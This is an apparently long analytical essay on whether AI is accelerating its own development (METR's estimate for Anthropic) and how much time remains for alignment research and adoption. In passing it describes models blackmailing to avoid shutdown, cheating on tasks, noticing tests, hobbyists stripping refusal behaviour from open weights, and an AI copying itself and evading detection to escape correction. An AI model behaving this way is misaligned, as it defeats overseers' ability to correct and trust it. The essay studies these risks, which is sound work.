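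By Davidson's standard, the takeoff may have begun. He expected AI to be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8 when his takeoff started, and 1.7 lies within that range. But his definition concerns the share of cognitive work that AI could do across the whole economy, which METR did not study. The Automated Coder test concerns only coding. METR found that people still make the most important contributions, but those contributions may have little to do with writing code, so the finding doesn't settle whether AI has passed that test.

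Choosing an earlier starting date for the takeoff doesn't add any time for alignment work. If the takeoff began in October 2025 rather than in 2027, it will last longer, but the time before it is shorter by the same amount. However, anyone who plans to work harder on alignment once the takeoff is under way can lose time by recognising the start late. Anthropic's faster pace began in October 2025, and METR's estimate of it became public thirteen months later. By comparison, forecasters' median estimates for the entire period from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI range from only 9 to 18 months.

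### How far the figure can be trusted

People outside the two organisations cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence, which they did. That evidence would not have settled everything, because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by arguing that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

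METR's estimate, the part that can be checked, is sensitive to the method. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low. If those scores were too low, part of the acceleration is an illusion, because they make an ordinary rate of growth look fast. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's real growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

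Chan and Huamani describe a further limitation of AECI in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. AECI covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR could not be sure that progress on messier work had accelerated as much. Top-expert-dominating AI has to be good at the messy work too, so a doubled rate of progress on AECI may mean less than a doubled rate of progress towards the end of the takeoff. The choice of tasks is less of a drawback for judging whether AI is speeding up its own development. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd said that he would watch Anthropic's index most closely. His best guess was that it contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's index, and he thinks these skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration,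 for instance if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar, but its public report suggested a lower figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR used one of the indicators in the private version to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

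The difference matters because Anthropic's safety commitments depend partly on such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its scaling policy. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, including where it stands against that policy.

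### A one-off doubling or a continuing acceleration

If Anthropic's pace has doubled once and will now hold steady, a takeoff that would have lasted six years might last three, and it will be even shorter if the pace is still rising. The two cases look much the same at first. Anthropic estimated that its leading models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year before the acceleration, and 1.9 times that is about 26. The table gives the points that Anthropic would gain from October 2026 under three assumptions.

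| Pace after October 2026 | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old rate | 7 | 14 | 27 |
| Stays at 1.9 times the old rate | 13 | 26 | 52 |
| Starts at 1.9 times the old rate and doubles every year | 15 | 37 | 112 |

After six months, a steady pace and a pace that doubles every year differ by only two or three points. Individual models vary by more than that. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, but it placed Claude Opus 4.7, released later, only one point above. After a year the difference is eleven points, which would be much harder to attribute to chance.

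Mythos Preview had raised the same problem earlier in the year, because a single model well above the trend could not show that the trend had changed. The lower result for Opus 4.7 made a one-off jump look more likely. As thezvi concedes, anyone who looks only at released models can still argue that there was one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. METR had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. When it included the newest scores, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

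Several strong models in a row are better evidence of a faster rate than a single strong model, and they make a return to the old rate less likely. They are weaker evidence on whether the rate is still rising. The 1.9 is a single slope fitted to about a year of results, and it could come from a pace that jumped in October 2025 and then held steady or from one that climbed throughout the year.

Knowing the cause of an acceleration would help, because a new training method can make progress faster once without making it faster again. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found strong evidence of it in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Its researchers fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to past results and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. They could run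 the same test on Anthropic's models after another year of releases. If AI's help with research is the main cause, the pace should rise again after Anthropic's staff start using each better model, with a delay while they train the next one.

An assistant can also speed up only the work it assists with. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least nine-tenths of the work, probably including some of the choices about goals that Claude still made badly. AI starting to make the most important contributions by itself would therefore be a stronger sign of continuing acceleration than another high score on an index of well-specified tasks.

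METR found no evidence that a shortage of chips, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic showed it more, and it had little confidence in the conclusion. Forecasters have also been wrong about the pace of progress recently. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to produce a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data on the share of research that Claude leads and gets nearly full automation by the end of 2027. He assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, but METR's study doesn't strongly support this.

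### Why the usable time may end early

People could lose control of AI well before the takeoff ends, because a misaligned AI needs only enough ability to stop them from correcting it. Suppose a system can copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, earn the money to pay for them and avoid detection. It may still be mediocre at physics and bad at writing novels, and the takeoff may have years to run. But if nobody can find and stop all the copies, a later discovery about how to train aligned systems won't change how the remaining copies behave.

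Kokotajlo made a broader version of this argument in a 2020 essay, *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over*. He wrote that the date that matters for people trying to reduce the risk is when they lose the ability to do so, which could be years before any AI is in control. In one of his examples, a company has built and contained a very capable AI. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Their systems might take years to gain power, but it is already too late to prevent that. In another example, much weaker systems have spread through the economy and are so profitable that political opposition makes it impossible to slow down.

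Both examples depend on what alignment researchers have ready. If the first company already had a reliable method with a low alignment tax, it could give the method to the other developers, who would have little reason to refuse it, and the same month would not be a point of no return. A method with a high tax would be much less likely to change the outcome. Earlier alignment research can therefore postpone the point of no return, particularly research that lowers the tax.

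Research finished after the point of no return comes too late, even if it is correct, because nobody who would use it can still affect the outcome. Research finished shortly before may also be too late. Suppose a takeoff lasts eighteen months and the point of no return comes after twelve. If it takes six months to build a new method into the leading systems and get every developer who matters to use it, researchers must have the method by month six. If people also take four months to agree that the takeoff has begun, anyone who waits for that agreement has two months for the research.

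An accelerating takeoff can leave more usable time than a steady one of the same length. Suppose a takeoff lasts three years and the point of no return comes when AI has covered half the distance to the end. If progress is steady, that happens after 18 months. If the speed of progress doubles every year, it happens after 26 months, eight months later, because AI covers most of the distance late in the takeoff.

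But the extra months come when the systems are weakest. With steady progress, AI covers each of the first two quarters of the distance in 9 months, while with accelerating progress it takes about 17 months for the first and 8.5 for the second. Researchers therefore gain no time just before the point of no return, when the systems available to them most resemble the dangerous ones. The extra time is valuable mainly for work that doesn't need such systems.

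### Gradual loss of control, or none

Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes how people could lose control to AI without any sudden seizure of power. In this scenario, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and these goals slowly diverge from what people want. People keep adjusting the measures, but they understand less and less of what is happening. Christiano also expected that some systems might learn to seek influence. As society hands them more of its work, it eventually reaches a point where it could not recover if many of them failed at once.

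On this account, there is a point of no return, but perhaps no event marks it. In 2023 Christiano estimated a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, so he was also worried about other irreversible mistakes. His ten years begin when AI has already replaced human labour, which is at or after the end of the takeoff as defined here. His estimate therefore doesn't show how much of the damage would come after the takeoff, when some time for alignment work might remain.

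Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Governments need citizens who work and pay taxes, and companies need employees and customers, so both have a reason to serve people's interests. If AI does the work, they have less reason to, and people may be unable to regain control. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its developer intended. If they are right, a long usable window could still end badly for a reason that solving the alignment problem would not remove.

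Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think the loss of control is avoidable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because businesses had to reorganise around it. They distinguished an AI's capability from its power, and argued that people decide how much power it has when they choose where and how to use it. In their view, alignment researchers may not face a point of no return and can correct mistakes as they appear.

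METR's results do not refute this. Narayanan and Kapoor's main claims are about the spread of AI through the economy, whereas METR measured how quickly one company improves its models. But AI that helps to build its successor doesn't have to spread first, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow that process. The disagreement is about whether a very capable system could gain power that nobody had given it. The Indian Express notes that autonomous AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, so agents can sometimes enter systems they weren't meant to access. Keeping people out of every important decision would take far more power than that. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect better security and monitoring to stop AI from gaining such power, while Kokotajlo's argument requires only that one system, at some stage of the takeoff, permanently evade those safeguards.

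## How much time alignment needs

Alignment needs enough time to find a method, build it into a leading system and get every other developer who matters to use it. These steps can overlap, because a company can build in an early version of a method while researchers are still improving it. Adding up the time each step takes may therefore overstate the total.

### What counts as a solution

How long it takes to find a method depends on what the method has to achieve. In the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people solve the problem if, without a loss of control, they build superintelligent AI agents, can safely get those agents to do their most useful work, and so gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. By "superintelligent" he means far better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task. In a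 loss of control, AI systems seek power in ways that neither their designers nor their users intended, and succeed so widely that they become the dominant actors on the planet.

People could also stay safe without solving the problem in this sense, either by not building superintelligent agents or by using them only for a few safe tasks, such as mathematics research. Carlsmith thinks both options should stay open, but he focuses on a full solution because companies may build such agents quite soon.

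His definition is stricter than some standards and looser than others.

| Standard | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Safe help from AI below superintelligence | Trust such AI to help make later systems safe |
| Carlsmith's solution | Build superintelligent agents and safely get their main benefits |
| Safety at all scales | Do the same with the most capable agents that anyone could ever build |
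| Fully competitive safety | Do that while keeping pace with developers who take no precautions |
| Complete alignment | Build superintelligence that shares the values people would hold after unlimited reflection |

The work increases with each row, from the first to the fourth. Carlsmith thinks people today do not need to go beyond the second row, because safe superintelligent systems could help with the rest. If those systems tried their hardest and could not find a safe way to build more capable systems, people working alone would not have found a way either. He also sees a case for aiming at the first row, because AI less capable than superintelligence might already improve safety research a great deal.

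The last row comes from an older argument, which Carlsmith associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If nobody can contain or correct a superintelligence, it will pursue its goals without limit, so developers must get those goals exactly right the first time. Carlsmith doesn't accept the premise. He thinks developers may be able to restrict what the system can do, train it to follow rules such as not lying, and keep the ability to shut it down. If he is wrong about all of these, the easier standards are unsafe and the time needed could be much longer.

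Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, aims for the first row. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he wrote that his field has to build a model that is as good at alignment research as its human researchers, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. The field would then not have to align superintelligence directly. He thought this goal was in sight, while the problem of aligning superintelligence was still unsolved. His estimate of the time needed is therefore short for the first row and open for the second. It also assumes that the automated researcher can align superintelligence in time, which is a separate question.

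A standard for when alignment is solved must also set an acceptable chance of failure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress. Someone who accepts a risk of that size could call the work finished. The computer scientist Stuart Russell would not, because he thinks companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Reducing a small chance of failure to a tiny one could take much of the remaining time.

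### Deadlines and estimates for finding a method

The best-known deadline came from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a new team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, that would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to do the remaining alignment work. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years. A footnote added that a solution would have to include enough evidence to convince the machine-learning and safety communities.

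This was ambitious for the time. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the same period, counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of about 400 employees at the company. It found very little research anywhere that addressed the core of the problem and had a plan to solve it in under five years.

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One of the people Kahn cites said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, so it could have meant 5 percent a year or almost nothing until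 the fourth year. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including co-founder John Schulman's.

The four-year target depended on the team having a fifth of the company's chips, which it never got, so none of this shows that four years was too short. It does show that a company can lose time for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the research. The original deadline was July 2027. Two and a half years into the four, Leike still described the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved, though he was more optimistic than ever.

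In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the narrower target of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). The method was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Dataconomy's *Anthropic wil AI tegen 2027 decoderen* (2025) adds that the "brain scans" Anthropic envisioned, which would look for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, might take five to ten years to develop. They would then arrive between 2030 and 2035, and any problems they found would still have to be fixed.

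Few researchers have published an estimate of the work that remains. One of the most detailed is in *How hard a problem is alignment* (Dearnaley, 2026), which starts from a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and a famous unsolved mathematical problem called P versus NP, to impossible. Dearnaley asked language models to estimate how many person-years each had taken. They estimated 15,000 to 30,000 over two centuries for steam engine safety, and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo. For alignment so far, the estimates ranged from 3,600 to 27,000, with a middle value of about 10,000.

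He then compared what each field had achieved after a similar amount of work. Alignment seemed less advanced than steam-engine safety had been and more advanced than rocketry, so he judged that it would probably take more total work than steam-engine safety and less than rocketry. His gut feeling was that researchers had done about 10 percent of that work, or 20 percent without counting the laborious detailed work that AI might take over.

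Dearnaley calculated how much of the alignment problem would be solved in five years, starting from either 10 or 20 percent solved today. If the field kept growing by 20 percent a year, those shares would rise to 25 and 50 percent. If it grew by 50 percent a year, they would rise to 40 and 80 percent. Continuing his arithmetic until the problem is solved gives the number of years remaining. The table assumes that researchers have done 10,000 person-years of work so far.

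| Size of the whole job | Share done | Years left at 20% growth | Years left at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like steam-engine safety (22,500 person-years) | 44% | 4 | 3 |
| Dearnaley's higher guess | 20% | 9 | 6 |
| Dearnaley's lower guess | 10% | 13 | 8 |
| Like Apollo (3.5 million person-years) | 0.3% | 32 | 16 |

The estimates range from three to 32 years and depend more on the size of the job than on the growth of the field. The calculation also assumes that every person-year brings the same progress, which is wrong if some steps must be done in sequence. It is completely wrong if alignment resembles P versus NP, so that the solution depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Most of the work so far may then contribute nothing, and hiring more people may not help. Dearnaley doubts this, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions rather than a single discovery,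 but he can't rule it out.

Some researchers think very little work is left. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. He expects current methods to be enough, partly because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Most alignment researchers seem less confident. In one survey, they most often chose "somewhat disagree" in response to the statement that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI.

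### Building the method into a leading system

A company that has an alignment method still has to build a system with it, and that may take longer than building one without it. In 2017, Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas about how to make AI capable and similar amounts of computing power. One cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of producing an aligned advanced AI above 25 percent. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project normally takes longer by at least 50 percent or two years, whichever is less.

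If the reckless project takes *T* years, then

**extra time for the careful project ≥ the smaller of *T*/2 and 2 years**

For a one-year project, half of *T* is six months, so the careful version takes at least eighteen months. The two-year limit applies when the reckless project takes more than four years, so the careful version of a six-year project takes at least eight years. These are the minimum delays for a better than one-in-four chance of success. A company that wanted a 99 percent chance would presumably need longer.

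The extra time needed to align a system is an alignment tax. It matters most when a less careful rival is close behind. If a company is four months ahead of that rival, a six-month delay puts it two months behind.

Yudkowsky argued mainly by analogy with other kinds of engineering. Engineers can't repair most space probes after launch, so they check them far more thoroughly than machines they can fix later. NASA has produced almost faultless software for some projects at about a hundred times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, kept it smaller than the larger Linux systems, and Yudkowsky guessed that approving each part added well over 50 percent to development time. He also thought people habitually underestimate such delays. In one experiment, students' "average" forecasts of how long their work would take were about the same as their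 "best case" forecasts, and the work usually took a little longer than their worst case.

He also listed extra work and constraints specific to AI. A careful company would have to build monitoring tools, perhaps including a separate AI to inspect the first one. It couldn't use a huge neural network for any part that its engineers needed to understand. It would keep the system off rented computers, and people would approve the system's major actions and question it at length about the likely consequences of its plans. When something strange happened, the company would stop to find the cause instead of trying patches until the system seemed to work again.

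His colleague Nate Soares wrote a related list in the same year, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. Soares imagined a company that could have a self-improving AI within a year if it ignored safety. Its engineers might want an alarm for when the AI thinks about something forbidden, but be unable to read its thoughts. Or they might find that the AI is pursuing the wrong goal, and that they can change the goal only by retraining it on data that doesn't exist. Fixing any one of these problems might take months. According to a note published with the list, Soares and Yudkowsky thought a careful company would need more than a year's lead. That is at least twice the minimum in Yudkowsky's formula for a project of this length.

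The comparison with space probes is strongest for a system that could do irreparable harm the first time it fails, but it is weaker as a guide to how long the work takes. Engineers write a probe's software line by line, so the time they need to check it grows with the amount of code. A trained model has no such lines to check, and its developers mostly change its behaviour by training it again. This can be quick but unreliable, because they may not know what else has changed.

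Recent practice suggests a smaller delay than Yudkowsky's minimum, at least for existing models. Anthropic found that some of its models would act against people's interests when carrying out tasks on their own, for instance by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Anthropic addressed this with a modest amount of additional training data, and according to Leike, the behaviour fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. That model was released four months after Claude Opus 4, and Claude Opus 4.5, which was even better aligned, followed two months later. A 50 percent delay would be hard to fit into that schedule.

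Some of the items on the two lists have also turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares expected. Anthropic already uses one AI to inspect another. Reasoning models write out their steps, so developers can read at least some of their thoughts. Dearnaley cites a study in which monitors that saw only a model's actions caught 60 percent of its attempts to cheat on tasks, while monitors that read its reasoning caught 95 percent. Repairs can be fairly quick too. In February 2025 researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave maliciously in general, and by June several teams had explained why and shown how to reverse it. That still took four months, so a company that had to stop for three such problems in a row would lose a year.

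Even a reckless company would do some alignment work, because customers don't want a model that flatters them or fakes its test results. This reduces the difference between the two projects, although the company could stop as soon as its customers were satisfied.

The evidence from current models is limited because no company has built the same system twice, once carefully and once recklessly, and compared the times. Today's companies may be closer to Yudkowsky's reckless project than to his careful one, since they use huge neural networks for everything and rent computers from one another. Avoiding these practices may be an unnecessary precaution, or companies may be skipping work that they will later need. Soares warned that a team that keeps removing symptoms will eventually eliminate the warning signs without making the system safe. Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy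 mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Yudkowsky's claim is about systems whose output researchers can no longer read and understand.

The formula is also ambiguous for a company that releases a new model every few months. If each model counts as a six-month project, the careful version takes three months longer. If the project is the company's whole ten-year effort to reach superintelligence, the delay is two years. Yudkowsky's comparison ends with superintelligence, so the second reading is closer to what he meant. The delay might then come all at once near the end, so a series of on-time releases before that would not be evidence against the formula.

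### Getting every developer to use it

Byrnes estimated that adoption could take years or decades after someone has worked out how to build aligned systems. Other developers have to become convinced that the method works and that using it is in their interest. If some refuse, standards committees and governments have to act, and if those developers are in other countries, governments may need a treaty. Byrnes pointed out that committees work very slowly, and quoted the saying that science advances one funeral at a time.

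With a low alignment tax, most of these steps may be unnecessary. Leike observed that models from OpenAI and Google became better aligned at around the same time as Anthropic's, and that by the end of 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.5. No treaty required this. The companies had commercial reasons to want well-behaved models, and the alignment tax was close to zero. This is encouraging, but the same may not happen with more than three companies or a higher tax. Carlsmith adds that nearly every developer has a reason to avoid losing control of its own AI, so better information about the danger, or a shared alignment method, might persuade even a careless developer to act more safely. OpenAI's plan for the Superalignment team included sharing its results widely.

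Suppose instead that a safe system costs 10 percent more to build. In the discussion Byrnes was answering, one participant thought a few small AI companies might agree to pay that, but that persuading a trillion-dollar company to give up 10 percent of its budget would take a lot of public pressure. On this view, a slow takeoff makes adopting safe systems harder, because AI companies have time to grow large and profitable before the most dangerous systems arrive. Another participant replied that a slow takeoff also leaves time for small accidents, which would frighten customers and regulators into demanding safer products. Both effects seem plausible, and it isn't clear which would be stronger.

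Developers can also undo alignment after adopting it. Leike wrote that it would be fairly easy to make a malicious version of Claude that was just as capable. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough skill can retrain it. Dearnaley says that researchers in 2024 found the internal signal that makes such models refuse harmful requests, and that hobbyists began suppressing it very soon afterwards. This matters little while the altered models are weak. If open models were ever capable enough to threaten human control, the number of developers who would have to adopt alignment could grow from a handful to thousands, and adoption might never be complete.

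Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem doesn't require other companies to adopt the solution. He accepts that one company could meet it too late, because a rogue AI is already loose elsewhere or less careful companies hold most of the power. But that company would have safe superintelligent help, which it could use to design safety methods that take fewer resources or to negotiate with its rivals. If this help is as useful as he hopes, the decades Byrnes feared might shrink considerably, although governments would still have to agree to whatever the AI proposed.

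### Why the total is unknown

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much work remains. Person-years measure effort, but a field can put thousands of them into ideas that lead nowhere. Surveys usually measure the estimated chance of failure instead. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports median answers of 20 and 30 percent to two such questions. These figures can't be converted into years, since someone who gives a 30 percent chance of failure may expect alignment to take a long time, or may expect it to be quick but doubt that companies will make the effort.

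There is no agreed test of whether alignment has succeeded. Leike considers automated auditing the best measure available, but very imperfect. One AI puts a model in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another AI judges how it behaves. A model might behave well because it recognises the test, but Leike thinks this effect is small. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice that it was being tested, the final model noticed less often and also behaved better. He doesn't claim to know whether the effect is small in other companies' models. With superhuman systems, he expects that researchers will be improving a score on a test that they can't inspect and don't fully trust.

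Without such a test, people can agree about today's models and still disagree about how much work is left. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he titled the essay in which he said so *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Garriga-Alonso would agree about current models, but he concluded that his work was no longer needed. OpenAI's standard in 2023 was evidence that would convince the machine-learning and safety communities, but the company never specified what that evidence would be. Until researchers agree on it, some developers may declare the problem solved and move on to more powerful systems while others are still looking for a method.

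## Work that more researchers cannot speed up

A takeoff would probably bring a lot of money and talent into alignment. In Dearnaley's estimates, faster growth of the field brings the solution years closer, because he counts every person-year as equal progress. That assumption works for research that people can divide among themselves, but not for research in which each step has to wait for the result of the one before. Recruits may also arrive too late to help, because training a human researcher takes years, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out. Developers could add AI researchers much faster.

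### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares illustrated this problem with a hypothetical example in *A note about differential technological development*. He was arguing against researchers who speed up AI and defend their work by saying that it helps alignment even more. In his example, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. If only a tenth of the researchers did the job correctly, and only half the time, 1,800 people could still finish in ten years. The other 100 person-years fall into four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them.

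One reader found the model confusing, and Soares didn't spell out how the pieces fit together. His conclusion requires the four long pieces to run in parallel, because one after another they would take a century. Four people can then finish them in 25 years while everyone else does the remaining work. They finish a year early if advanced AI is 26 years away, but a year late if it is 24 years away, even if all the other work is complete. A project that supplied all 900 person-years but brought advanced AI two years closer could therefore turn success into failure, though it would look like a large gain to anyone who counted only person-years.

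The general rule is

**time needed ≥ the larger of (longest chain of dependent steps) and (total work ÷ number of researchers)**

With Soares's numbers, the rule gives these times.

| Researchers | Total work ÷ researchers | Longest chain | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 25 years | 100 years |
| 20 | 50 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| 400 | 2.5 years | 25 years | 25 years |
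| 4,000 | 3 months | 25 years | 25 years |

In this model, doubling the number of fully productive researchers halves the time until there are 40 of them, after which hiring more makes no difference. At the rate of waste Soares allowed for, it would take about 800 people to do the work of those 40. Cotton-Barratt and Ord hoped that alarm about AI would multiply the effort on alignment by a hundred or more. A hundredfold increase would save 75 years if the field started with ten fully productive researchers, but no time if it started with 40.

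The work can take longer than the minimum the rule gives. If the five-year pieces apply a theory that the long pieces must first produce, nobody can start them until year 25, and the job takes 30 years. Advanced AI that was 26 years away would then arrive too soon, even without the two-year loss.

### Why the chains might be long

Soares expects long chains of sequential work because he thinks alignment needs concepts that nobody has yet. He compares this work to Einstein's development of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, and doubts that either could have happened without someone withdrawing for several years to rethink the basic ideas. Einstein took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915. Having more physicists might have produced more people capable of developing the theory, but they could not have divided the thinking among themselves.

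Soares also thinks a field may need several generations of researchers. The first generation builds its methods around a subtly wrong framing. Its students learn those methods well enough to see the fault and are young enough to try something else, so they find a better framing. He sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that five years would be enough, however important the field had become by then. He regards even 25 years as fast. Quantum physics roughly fits that figure, since Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900 and physicists had a full theory by about 1926. But Soares chose cases in which progress had waited for new concepts, so they show that long chains occur and are only weak evidence of how often.

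His clearest example of work that people can share is studying how an existing AI behaves. Thousands of researchers can question the same model, and few have to wait for anyone else's results. The research on models that turned malicious after training on insecure code was work of this kind. Soares's rule of thumb is that research becomes more serial the more it depends on having the right concepts, and he places much current alignment work in the middle. One reader of *A note about differential technological development* put interpretability there too, because someone had to find a good way to interpret modern language models before others could apply it.

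There is some evidence that large fields are slow to take up new concepts. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It used a measure of disruption that is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the older work it built on. The table gives its estimates of the share of papers in the top 5 percent for disruption, and the number of papers each share implies.

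| Papers published in the field per year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field that publishes a hundred times as many papers gets only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, and that when many new ideas arrive at once, none gets enough attention to catch on. The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changes much less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes, though field size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time, and citations are an indirect measure of ideas. These results suggest that the number of new ideas in alignment would grow much more slowly than the number of researchers.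 They don't show that a flood of new researchers would slow the field down, since larger fields still produce more disruptive papers.

A forum discussion, *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, produced a few suggestions for speeding up such work. One participant proposed taking every chore off the researchers' hands, even mowing their lawns, and giving them expert tutors so that they learn faster, which would shorten each step a little. Another proposed a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that perhaps 1 percent would succeed. If the teams' chances are independent, a hundred of them have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain of one. Someone replied that this is a good idea but doesn't quite answer the question, because it only sets many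 serial researchers to work side by side in the hope that one succeeds. Each team still has to get through the whole sequence of steps. More teams raise the chance that one finishes quickly, but they help much less if all of them were trained in the same mistaken framing, because they will then tend to fail together.

### Whether 25 years is the right number

Soares offered 25 years as an illustration and did not derive it. One reader asked him to be more quantitative, which is a serious objection because his conclusion depends entirely on the figure. If the longest chain took five years, 200 researchers could finish all 1,000 person-years of work in that time, and they would still have enough time if they lost two of their 26 years.

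Another reader thought the argument holds only if success requires a comprehensive theory of alignment. Engineers often work from a craft, a collection of methods they know to be reliable within certain limits without fully understanding why. If people had a craft good enough for AI of about human ability, they might be able to use that AI to extend the craft to the next generation. He called this "alignment escape velocity". Each extension must be ready before developers build the systems that need it, and he suggested that developers might have to agree to wait.

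His proposal replaces one long chain with many short ones, each of which has a deadline. If a new generation of AI appears every twelve months and researchers need nine months with each one to adapt their methods, they finish three months before the next arrives. If the interval shrinks to six months, they fall three months further behind with each generation. Hiring helps only if more people can shorten the nine months. The proposal therefore suits a takeoff that is slow throughout much better than one that starts slowly and accelerates.

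Research on making AI more capable may have serial steps too, which would make the takeoff longer. A reader asked Soares whether he had a similar model for building unaligned AI, and guessed that Soares thought few or no serial steps remained. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives reasons to expect some. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Much of the computation in a training run also has to wait for earlier computation. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but each experiment takes as long as before unless the chips are faster.

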